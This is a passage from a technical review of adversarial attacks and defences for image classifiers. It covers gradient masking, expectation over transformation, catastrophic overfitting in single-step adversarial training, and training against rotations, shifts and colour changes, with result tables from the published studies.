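Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness when they classify. One such defence resizes each picture to a random size and pads it with zeros at random positions. A gradient computed for one size and position may be of little use for the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the average over the random transformations $t$:

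$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

In practice, the attacker draws several transformations at each step and averages their gradients. The designers of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as "computationally impossible". EOT cut the defence's accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Stochastic activation pruning, another defence, randomly switches off parts of the network. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks, and averaging ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to 0%.

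Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs many rounds of computation, each feeding the next. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds, and the product can become extremely small or extremely large. Defense-GAN, for instance, is a purification defence, which means it passes the input through a generative model before classifying it. It runs an optimisation loop to find the closest image to the input that its generator can produce, then classifies that image instead.

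Reparameterisation lets the attacker avoid differentiating through the defence's loop. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and the defence $g$ leaves its outputs unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and then searches over $z$. Against Defense-GAN, the generator can serve as $h$. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which showed that Defense-GAN's principle was unsound, because a perfect version of the defence would pass those images on unchanged. The real loop is imprecise and alters the images, so their published result used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, a purification defence with a different generative model.

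### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues applied these attacks to the defences in nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The table shows results for four of the seven, including two versions of one.

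| Defence | Gradients | Data | Original accuracy under attack | Accuracy under adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
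| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The count of seven is slightly too high, because one of the papers proposed a way to detect adversarial examples that its authors said they had not intended as a defence. Without attacking the detector's gradients, Athalye and colleagues showed that it misses adversarial examples that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, even when the attacker knows nothing about the detector.

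The two papers that did not rely on gradient masking both used adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Adding thermometer encoding to it reduced that to 30%. The designers of the encoding had trained the network using their own attack, which worked poorly against the encoding, so the network was never trained on strong adversarial examples. Masking had therefore undermined the inner maximisation during training as well as the evaluation.

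### When confidence rounds to zero

An attack can also fail for a purely numerical reason, which the two-input classifier from the hand-worked PGD example can illustrate. Multiply its weights by ten, so that the score is $s = 20x_1 - 10x_2$ and the input $(0.5,\ 0.8)$ scores 2. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, the lowest-scoring corner of the square is $(0.4,\ 0.9)$, where the score is −1, so an adversarial example exists. The gradient of the loss $\log(1+e^{-s})$ at the starting point is

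$$-\frac{(20,\,-10)}{1+e^{2}} \approx (-2.4,\ 1.2),$$

and PGD with steps of 0.06 reaches the corner in two steps, as before.

Now multiply the score by 60. The sign of $60s$ is always the sign of $s$, so the classifier gives the same answer to every input as before, and the adversarial example has not moved. But the gradient is now

$$-\frac{60\,(20,\,-10)}{1+e^{120}}.$$

The factor $e^{-120}$ is about $8\times10^{-53}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. ℓ∞ PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would have been enough, but the sign of zero is zero. The attack therefore stays at $(0.5,\ 0.8)$ however many steps the evaluator allows, and the evaluator counts the input as robust. Dividing the score by 60 before computing the loss restores the old gradient, and the attack succeeds again. A random starting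 point might also let the attack succeed, but only if the score there is much lower.

The same thing happens with many classes. If $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$, $p_i$ its probability and $y$ the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

As the network's confidence $p_y$ approaches 1, every coefficient in the cross-entropy gradient approaches zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero in almost every coordinate. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. AutoAttack's ratio loss avoids this failure.

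Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, report a clean accuracy of 81.30% for the same defence. Its accuracy was still 79.12% after 100 steps of PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy loss, but only 40.12% when they rescaled the network's scores at every step, close to the 39.77% under AutoAttack. Their method divides the scores by the gap between the top two, then applies a factor chosen to maximise the gradient relative to the rounding error. On the other CIFAR-10 networks they tested at ℓ∞ limits of about 8/255, rescaling lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points. Rounding may not explain all of that, because rescaling also changes how much weight the gradient gives to each wrong class.

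Gradients can vanish in this way even in a model with no defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained six ordinary classifiers to tell filled bubbles from blank ones on scanned US ballots. The task is easy, and some of the networks became almost completely certain of their answers. For one of them, a 20-layer ResNet, the gradient at the first step of PGD was exactly zero on all 1,000 bubbles tested.

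They traced the cause by hand on two similar images. On the first, the network's scores for the two classes were 49.2 and −48.6, so the probability of the wrong class was about $e^{-97.8}$, or $3\times10^{-43}$. The computation rounded this to zero, which made the gradient zero too. On the second, the scores were 18.5 and −18.1, the probability was about $10^{-16}$, and the gradient was nonzero.

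Another copy of the ResNet, trained on data that included ambiguous marks, gave impossible results. Under APGD with cross-entropy, its accuracy rose from 16.8% at a limit of 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255, and was still 64.4% when the attacker could change every pixel to any value. When Mahmood and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the difference between the two scores, accuracy fell to 0% at every limit they tried. The first ResNet's accuracy at 8/255 was 100% with either loss. At 64/255, it was 100% with cross-entropy but 50% with the score difference. Zero gradients had led to an overestimate of its robustness only at the larger limits, where there were adversarial examples for the attack to miss.

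### How training can produce masking by itself

In adversarial training, the network's weights affect both sides of the problem, since the attack in the inner maximisation uses the network's own gradients. Training can therefore lower the loss on attacked images by making the attack worse. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this is a real danger with single-step attacks such as FGSM. A sufficiently flexible network can minimise the loss on FGSM examples in two ways:

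$$L(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}) \approx \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x') \approx 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad L(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}) \ll \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x').$$

On the left, the loss is low throughout the ball, so the network is robust. On the right, the loss curves so sharply near the image that the single step ends at a harmless image, while damaging images remain elsewhere in the ball. The training objective does not distinguish between these two cases. Tramèr and colleagues compare the second to reward hacking, in which a system achieves its formal objective in a way its designer did not want.

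They tested this on a version of Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, that two of the co-authors had earlier helped to train against a single-step attack. The attack moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives error rates at a limit of 16/256.

| Attack | Error, undefended network | Error, single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
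| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The defence looked almost perfect when tested with the attack used in training, but examples computed on a different network fooled it more often than examples computed from its own gradients. A random step followed by a gradient step also caused more errors than two gradient steps. Near the image, the trained network's gradient was less useful for finding adversarial examples than a random direction. The average gradient there was larger than in the undefended network (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss had not simply become flat. Single-step examples made from the trained network were also less effective against other networks. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of those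 made from the undefended network.

The remedy was to take some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training cannot influence. This lowered the highest error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%. White-box attacks with several steps, or with a random first step, were about as effective as before.

The collapse, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting, can happen partway through training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compares the losses that FGSM and PGD produce during single-step training. The two are similar at first, but the PGD loss later becomes much larger because the loss surface has developed sharp curvature near the images. When the network trains on PGD examples instead, the two losses stay close throughout training. Anyone who monitors training with FGSM alone will miss the collapse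 and think the network is becoming more robust.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) observed one such collapse by training CIFAR-10 networks with the same recipe more than once. The results below are for a perturbation limit of 8/255. The last column shows how closely the direction of FGSM's perturbation matches that of a 10-step PGD attack, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

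| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ResNet-18) | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06 |
| PGD | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| FGSM, stable run | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% | 0.70 |
| FGSM, collapsed run | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Feature scattering | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% | 0.45 |

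The collapsed run is more accurate than the stable one on clean images and under FGSM, but it has no robustness. With FGSM training at 16/255, the network correctly labelled 71.0% of clean images and 88.5% of images attacked with FGSM at that limit, so the attack was making the images easier to classify.

Feature scattering's weakness is harder to detect. In training, this defence perturbs a batch of images to push their internal features away from those of the clean batch, without using the labels. An evaluator who ran only PGD would report 67.5% accuracy, the second-highest figure in the table, but AutoAttack cuts it to 39.0%. Gomes also tried a black-box attack, SPSA, which left accuracy at 67.0%. Its agreement with PGD is weak evidence of robustness, because SPSA uses no gradients from the network but estimates the local slope from the outputs, so the same loss surface can mislead both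 attacks. The scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests a test set of about 200 images, but a gap of 28.5 points is far too large to be sampling noise. The experiments don't show which of AutoAttack's components found the extra adversarial examples, so the mechanism remains unclear.

The evidence that TRADES masks gradients is weaker, and I have it only second-hand. In a review of the field in *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight. They reportedly reduced the effect by adding random noise to the training images. Talluri is not always careful with sources, however. The review says that AutoAttack lowered published accuracies by more than ten points "in most cases", but Croce and Hein counted 13 such models out of more than 50. Masking also does not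 affect every TRADES network. Yu and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10 that scored 55.21% under PGD with cross-entropy and 53.08% under AutoAttack, which is an ordinary gap.

### Masking and other failed searches

Researchers use the term "gradient masking" in a wide and a narrow sense. Mahmood and colleagues use it whenever a white-box attack estimates the gradient incorrectly. Their ballot classifiers mask gradients by this definition, and they believe they are the first to report masking in undefended networks. Papernot and Goodfellow used the term only for an effect of a defence.

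The term "gradient masking" is more useful in its narrow sense, which covers only defended models. A failed search is any case in which an attack misses adversarial examples that exist. Gradient masking is one cause of failed searches, and obfuscated gradients are gradient masking that results from the defence's design. The ballot classifiers' zero gradients caused failed searches but were not gradient masking, because the classifiers had no defence. Some overconfident text classifiers have the same problem.

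Searches can also fail when the evaluator allows too few steps or picks a bad step size, or when the loss has many local maxima. Suppose an attacker may rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees. The loss has a small peak at 5 degrees, where the classifier is still right, and a higher one at 25 degrees, where it is wrong. A gradient attack that starts at 0 degrees climbs the first peak and stops there. This can happen even when the gradients are accurate and the network has no defence. Searching the full range of angles would find the error.

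If an attack does equally badly on defended and undefended networks, it overstates the accuracy of both, but some of the difference between them may be real. Masking inflates only the defended network's score, so the apparent gain may be entirely false. Running the same attack on an undefended network of the same design helps tell the two situations apart. In the Inception results, a random first step raised the error by 38 points on the network with single-step training and by 10 points on the undefended one. Some roughness near the images was therefore there already, and single-step training made it much worse.

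It can be hard to decide what counts as gradient masking. Talluri describes "imbalanced gradients" as a form of masking distinct from obfuscated gradients. They occur when one part of the loss dominates the gradient and pushes the attack in a poor direction. An attack that handles the parts of the loss separately reportedly beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Whether the imbalance counts as masking depends on whether the defences caused it or the loss function would have produced it in any network.

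### Measuring masking by degree

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient masking, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients. Gomes objected that such signs mostly indicate only whether a network masks its gradients, and looked for a measure of how strongly it does so. The two measures that worked best in the tests were the similarity between FGSM's and PGD's perturbations, and the similarity between PGD's perturbations at successive steps, which is low when the attack has to keep correcting its direction. Both need far less computation than AutoAttack, and across the networks tested, both tended to fall as the gap between FGSM accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy grew.

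These quantities measure how reliable the first gradient is, which is not quite the same as how far a defence misleads its evaluator. The undefended ResNet-18 has a similarity of 0.06 and the collapsed FGSM network 0.07, so similarity cannot distinguish an undefended network from a badly masked one. By this measure, the collapsed network is also a much worse case than feature scattering, which has a similarity of 0.48. That ranking is correct against FGSM, but PGD immediately reveals the collapsed network's weakness, while it overstates the accuracy of feature scattering by 28 points. Gomes adds that the values depend on the network's architecture, so each design needs its own reference value from a network already known to be robust.

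## How does training against rotations, colour shifts and lighting changes work?

The simplest semantically plausible perturbations take only a few numbers to describe. An angle and two distances specify how far someone has turned and shifted a photograph, and a change of hue, saturation, brightness or contrast takes one number each. Let $T(x;\delta)$ be the image that results from applying a change with parameters $\delta$ to $x$, and let $\Delta$ be the range the parameters may take. The perturbation set is then

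$$S(x) = \{T(x;\delta) : \delta \in \Delta\}.$$

The inner maximisation is now over $\delta$, to find the value that gives the highest loss. For a rotation with a shift, $\delta$ has 3 numbers, compared with the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. Projection is easy again, because clipping each parameter to its range keeps the image in the allowed set.

### Three ways to search for the worst rotation

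Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how well different attacks carry out this search. Their attacker rotates an image by an angle $\theta$ about its centre and then shifts it by $(\delta u, \delta v)$ pixels, which moves the pixel at $(u,v)$ to the point $(u',v')$ given by

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

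Rotating an image by 30 degrees and then shifting it 3 pixels along the first axis moves a pixel at (10, 0) to (11.66, 5). That point lies between two pixels, so the program computes pixel values as weighted averages of neighbouring ones. The averaging also lets the attacker compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the shift along each axis.

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of about 10% of the image's width (3 pixels on CIFAR-10, 24 on ImageNet), and filled the empty corners with black. They compared three attacks:

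- The gradient attack starts at a random point and takes 200 PGD steps, each a hundredth of the parameter's range.
- Worst-of-10 tries ten random transformations and keeps the most damaging one.
- Grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 in all.

The table gives the accuracy that remained. "Augmented" networks had trained on random rotations and shifts from the attacker's range.

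| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, augmented | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 66.0% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 62.7% | 85.9% | 63.1% | 66.1% |
| Worst of 10 | 20.1% | 79.9% | 47.8% | 50.6% |
| Grid of 775 | 2.8% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 32.9% |

Trying ten random transformations lowered accuracy far more than taking 200 gradient steps. A single random transformation left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 60.9% accuracy, so following the gradient from a random starting point did not help the attacker. On the augmented ImageNet network, the gradient attack did not lower accuracy compared with unaltered images.

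Cutting off the corners of the picture doesn't cause the damage. When Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested on pictures with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view, the grid still reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 6.6% accuracy. The filling still matters, since networks trained with black corners lost a good deal of accuracy when tested with mirror-image corners, and vice versa. Some of what a network learns from this training is therefore specific to the artificial edges, which real photographs of tilted objects don't have.

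### Why gradients fail without a defence

The ordinary network had no defence, so this is a failed search rather than gradient masking. The gradients are correct, but when Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against angle and shift, they found many low local maxima where a gradient attack gets stuck. On MNIST there were fewer peaks, but large flat areas gave the attack no slope to follow. For a sample of ImageNet pictures, the angles that fooled the network also formed several separate intervals between −30 and 30 degrees, with correct answers in between.

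Loss surfaces are irregular for pixel attacks too, yet PGD works much better on them. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters makes the difference. An attack that can change thousands of pixel values can usually find some direction that increases the loss when others don't, but an attack with three parameters soon runs out of directions. Having only three parameters also makes grid search practical, whereas a grid with just two options per pixel value would have $2^{3072}$ points.

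When tested only with the gradient attack, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network appears to withstand rotations and shifts on 63% of images, but the true figure is at most 2.8%. The gain from augmentation appears to be 23 points under the gradient attack, while grid search shows a gain of 56 points. The gradient attack understated the gain because it overestimated the robustness of the undefended network more than that of the augmented one.

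Relying on the gradient attack alone could also have reversed a ranking. Under that attack, a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations kept 33.2% accuracy, about 30 points less than the ordinary network, which suggests that ℓ∞ training seriously harms spatial robustness. Under the grid search, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 6.0% and the ordinary one 2.8%, so neither has much spatial robustness.

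The grid figures are also upper bounds on accuracy, since a network can fail on transformations between the grid points. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) repeated some tests with 7,500 transformations instead of 775. Accuracy fell by a further 1.3 to 2.5 points on three defended CIFAR-10 networks, which is small compared with the 60-point gap between the gradient attack and the grid.

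### Training on the worst of ten

Random augmentation trains a network on typical transformations, but the network can handle most of these and still fail on a few. Adversarial training should concentrate on the failures, but a full grid search for every image in every round would make training hundreds of times slower, and the gradient attack finds few failures. Engstrom and colleagues therefore used worst-of-10 as the inner maximisation. For each training image, the program draws ten random rotations and shifts, runs the network on all ten, and trains on the version with the highest loss. This requires ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training takes about six times as long.

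| Data and training | Clean accuracy | One random transformation | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of 10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, augmented | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst of 10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Random augmentation and worst-of-10 training give similar accuracy on randomly transformed CIFAR-10 pictures, but worst-of-10 training is ten points better on the worst transformation of each picture. On ImageNet it is twenty points better. Part of that gap may reflect a poor baseline, because random augmentation lowered the ImageNet network's clean accuracy by ten points while worst-of-10 training did not lower it, a difference the paper does not explain. The ordinary ImageNet network is a safer comparison because its clean accuracy matched that of the worst-of-10 network. Its accuracy under the grid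 was 31.4%, so worst-of-10 training still gains 21 points.

Training achieved these gains with a weak search. On the augmented CIFAR-10 network, grid search lowers accuracy by 31 points but ten random tries lower it by only 10, so the inner maximisation misses most of the images that some transformation would make the network misclassify. Engstrom and colleagues expected a more reliable search to give better results.

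They also tried a test-time defence that classifies several random rotations and shifts of the input and returns the most common answer. Combined with worst-of-10 training on a slightly wider range of transformations, it raised grid accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10, and their best ImageNet result was 56%. These figures come from grid search, which doesn't use gradients, so they don't depend on whether the vote hides the gradient. A gradient-based test of the vote would be suspect, for the same reasons that random resizing and padding failed as a defence.

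### Penalising changed predictions

Yang and colleagues got more robustness from the same search by adding a penalty to the loss. If $x'$ is the transformed image found by the search and $f_\theta$ gives the network's class probabilities, one version of their training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\,\|\,f_\theta(x)\big)\big].$$

The first term trains the model to predict the correct label for the transformed image. The second trains it to give the same probabilities for the transformed and original images, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. If the first term uses the original image instead, the loss is TRADES with rotations and shifts in place of pixel noise. The results below are for CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs. The exact form of the penalty varies slightly between rows.

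| Search during training | Penalty | Clean accuracy | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random transformation | No | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| One random transformation | Yes | 89.3% | 73.5% |
| Worst of 10 | No | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Worst of 10 | Yes | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| Gradient, 5 steps | No | 91.8% | 69.7% |
| Gradient, 5 steps | Yes | 90.0% | 78.9% |

With the penalty, a single random transformation per image did better than worst-of-10 without it, and took much less computation. Raising the number of random tries from 10 to 20 helped much less, adding at most about one point. Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the test grid, which favours the penalised networks a little. But they report that the penalty helped over a wide range of $\lambda$ values, and gains of 6 to 15 points are too large to come only from choosing $\lambda$ this way.

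The last two rows are surprising given Engstrom and colleagues' results. Gradient search is just as weak an attack here. The network trained with it and no penalty scored 89.9% against it, but the grid showed that the true figure was no higher than 69.7%. Yet gradient search was about as good as worst-of-10 as a training method, and with the penalty it gave the best result in the study. One likely reason is that an attack has a single chance to find an image's worst transformation, while training returns to each image about a hundred times, starting from a new random point each time. Training needs varied, fairly difficult examples, but they don't have to include the worst one.

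Yang and colleagues also prove that robustness to such transformations need not reduce clean accuracy. Suppose every image belongs to exactly one set of transformed versions, and all images in a set have the same distribution of labels. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss then also has the lowest ordinary loss. Norm balls do not satisfy the first condition because the balls around neighbouring images overlap. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed at varying angles, the penalised worst-of-10 network raised clean accuracy from 95.5% to 96.1%. On CIFAR-10, where most objects are upright, clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.4%.

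Another approach is to build the invariance into the network. Yang and colleagues tested a network designed to treat an image the same after a quarter-turn, reflection or shift. With ordinary training, its accuracy under the CIFAR-10 grid was only 16.9%. Adding random rotations during training raised that to 71.6%, still below the penalised networks. Shifts alone are easier to handle by design. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes an image transformer whose relative loss of accuracy under the worst shift on a grid was no more than about 2%, compared with 14% and 25% for comparable standard transformers.

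### Generalised adversarial training

Colour and lighting changes fit the same scheme. Hosseini and Poovendran's 2018 attack, which *SCOOTER* (2025) describes as the first unrestricted attack based on colour, shifts an image's hue and saturation but keeps its third colour component, value, fixed. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues combined such changes with rotation and an ordinary ℓ∞ perturbation, and trained networks against the combination, a method they call generalised adversarial training (GAT).

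| Change | Effect on the image | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | Turns every colour by the same angle on the colour wheel | −180° to 180° |
| Saturation | Multiplies the strength of every colour | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | Adds a constant to every pixel value (scale 0 to 1) | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | Multiplies every pixel value | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | Turns the image about its centre | −10° to 10° |
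| ℓ∞ perturbation | Changes each pixel value separately | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

Most of these ranges are modest, but the hue range covers the whole colour wheel. It allows purple dogs and green skies, and such images usually keep their label but don't look natural. For some classes, a hue shift can also make the label doubtful. ImageNet distinguishes lemons from oranges, for example, and colour is one of the main differences between them.

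The attack applies the changes one after another and optimises each in turn. For change $A_k$, with a parameter $\delta_k$ between $a_k$ and $b_k$, component-wise PGD repeats the step

$$\delta_k^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[a_k,\,b_k]}\Big(\delta_k^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{\delta_k} L(\theta, A_k(x;\delta_k^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

from a random starting value. For the five semantic changes $\delta_k$ is a single number, so the sign of the gradient only tells the attack whether to increase or decrease it. The step size $\eta$ is a fixed fraction of the range. With the seven steps used in training, it comes to about 3.6 degrees for rotation and 64 degrees for hue. Steps that large amount to a rough scan of the colour wheel.

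The order of the changes matters because the program clips pixel values to between 0 and 1 after each one. Take a pixel value of 0.9. Adding 0.2 for brightness gives 1.1, which the program clips to 1, and multiplying by 0.7 for contrast then gives 0.7. In the opposite order the result is 0.63 + 0.2 = 0.83. Six changes have 720 possible orders, so Hsiung and colleagues search for a damaging one by gradient as well. They keep a square array of weights in which $z_{ij}$ is the weight of change $j$ at place $i$ in the sequence, and every row and column sums to 1. At each place, they blend the results of all the changes according to their weights:

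$$x^{i} = \sum_{j} z_{ij}\, A_j(x^{i-1};\delta_j), \qquad x^0 = x.$$

The loss on the final blended image has a gradient with respect to the weights, although it has none with respect to the order itself. The attack raises the weights that increase the loss, rescales the rows and columns to sum to 1, and uses the largest weights to choose a new order. It then optimises the changes again in that order.

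The outer minimisation is standard. Training from scratch was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started from networks already trained against ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-50 on eight GPUs took about 16 hours with random orders and 28 hours with scheduled ones. On ImageNet, they used only random orders, and training took three days on 64 GPUs.

The following results are for ResNet-50 networks, with the attack scheduling the order.

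| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Five semantic changes | All six changes | AutoAttack (ℓ∞ only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ adversarial | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, GAT, random order | 82.3% | 66.0% | 18.8% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10, GAT, scheduled order | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
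| ImageNet, ℓ∞ adversarial | 62.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% | 28.9% |
| ImageNet, GAT, random order | 60.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% | 20.9% |

Hsiung and colleagues report that GAT gains 45 to 60 points against semantic changes on CIFAR-10, compared with networks given other kinds of adversarial training. An ordinary ResNet-50 handles these changes better than those networks do, so GAT's lead over it is smaller, at 22 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet. That lead is still large, but it appears only when several changes are combined. Against hue changes alone, the ordinary ImageNet network was 50.9% accurate and the GAT network 51.0%. Against each of the other four semantic changes alone, the ordinary network was more accurate, mainly because its clean accuracy was higher.

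It's less clear how much of the gain comes from searching for damaging changes. Hsiung and colleagues compared GAT with networks that received ℓ∞ adversarial training on randomly recoloured and rotated pictures. With a WideResNet-34, the best of these networks had 47.5% accuracy against the five semantic changes, compared with 67.8% for GAT with random orders. But the researchers generated the random pictures in advance, so the networks did not see new variations in each round. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that training on fresh random changes, with a penalty for changed predictions, would be a much stronger baseline, at least for rotations and shifts.

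Hsiung's group also runs *CARBEN*, a benchmark that ranks defences by their accuracy under these composite attacks. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) argues that changes to the whole image, such as a single hue shift, are weaker than attacks that warp or recolour it pixel by pixel, so it is unclear what CARBEN scores show about robustness to several kinds of attack.

### Does GAT's search miss errors too?

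In both training and evaluation, GAT uses gradient search over a few parameters, the method that failed for Engstrom and colleagues. Hsiung and colleagues describe the loss surface as highly complex and non-convex. In their tests, the attack stops as soon as the network makes a mistake. When they let it continue after a mistake, its success rate fell by about 2 percentage points, so the search sometimes finds an adversarial example but then moves on to an image the network classifies correctly.

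The results also depend heavily on how the attack searches. When Hsiung and colleagues optimised all the parameters together instead of one after another, the success rate of the attack with five semantic changes in scheduled order fell from 75.5% to 46.3% on the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, and from 19.8% to 9.0% on the GAT network with random orders. Both searches allowed the same changes, so the weaker one must have missed many errors.

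*Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, used the same parameter ranges as the later paper. Its baseline networks have the same names and clean accuracies, so they are probably the same networks. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 kept 16.1% accuracy against all six changes in the 2021 paper, but 3.7% in the later one. The 2021 attack apparently overstated the network's robustness by a factor of more than four, and the later attack may also miss some changes that fool the network.

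Hsiung and colleagues compared their attack with grid search. With five random restarts and ten steps per change, the attack found more errors than the grid and took much less computation. But a grid over five parameters is either coarse or very large. Five values per parameter give 3,125 combinations, and ten give 100,000. A coarse grid can easily miss narrow regions of error, so beating it doesn't show that an attack is close to the worst case. The comparison also leaves out random search, which takes little computation and beat gradient-based search in Engstrom and colleagues' tests.

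Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, describe GeoRobust, a better alternative to a grid that uses only the network's outputs. It divides the parameter space into boxes, tests the centre of each, and splits the boxes that could still contain a worse transformation, given their size and the result at their centre. Large unexplored boxes are therefore eventually split too, which keeps the search from getting stuck at a local maximum. If the network's output changes at a bounded rate, the search eventually gets arbitrarily close to the worst case. For small images, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, go further and prove that some networks withstand every rotation in a range.

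In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) compared GeoRobust with gradient search on rotation and contrast, two of GAT's five semantic changes. Their system locates the corners of a runway in a photograph and calculates the aircraft's position from them, rather than classifying the image. They counted a position error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. On 100 images, APGD, the improved PGD from AutoAttack, was no better than random search when it could only rotate the picture, and worse when it could also change the contrast. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and contrast factors from 0.7 to 1.4, the median error found by APGD levelled off at about 500 metres, while the median found by GeoRobust passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per image.

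Rough loss surfaces may not account for the whole gap. Theau and Ducoffe assigned a fixed error of 5,000 metres whenever the system found no runway, and a constant error gives a gradient attack no slope to follow. Even so, the old obstacle remains in a recent system, attacked over similar ranges with a stronger gradient method than component-wise PGD.

GAT's reported accuracies are therefore best read as loose upper bounds, and its advantage over undefended networks could be smaller or larger than reported. Hsiung and colleagues plotted the loss of selected images against each semantic parameter, and the curves for GAT were smoother, flatter and lower than those for the other networks. If that holds in general, gradient search misses fewer errors on GAT networks than on ordinary ones, and the published comparison understates GAT's gain, just as the gradient attack understated the gain from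 augmentation. The weak search did not necessarily harm GAT's training, since Yang and colleagues trained their most robust network with a gradient search that failed badly as an attack.

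## How does training against changes made by a generative model work?

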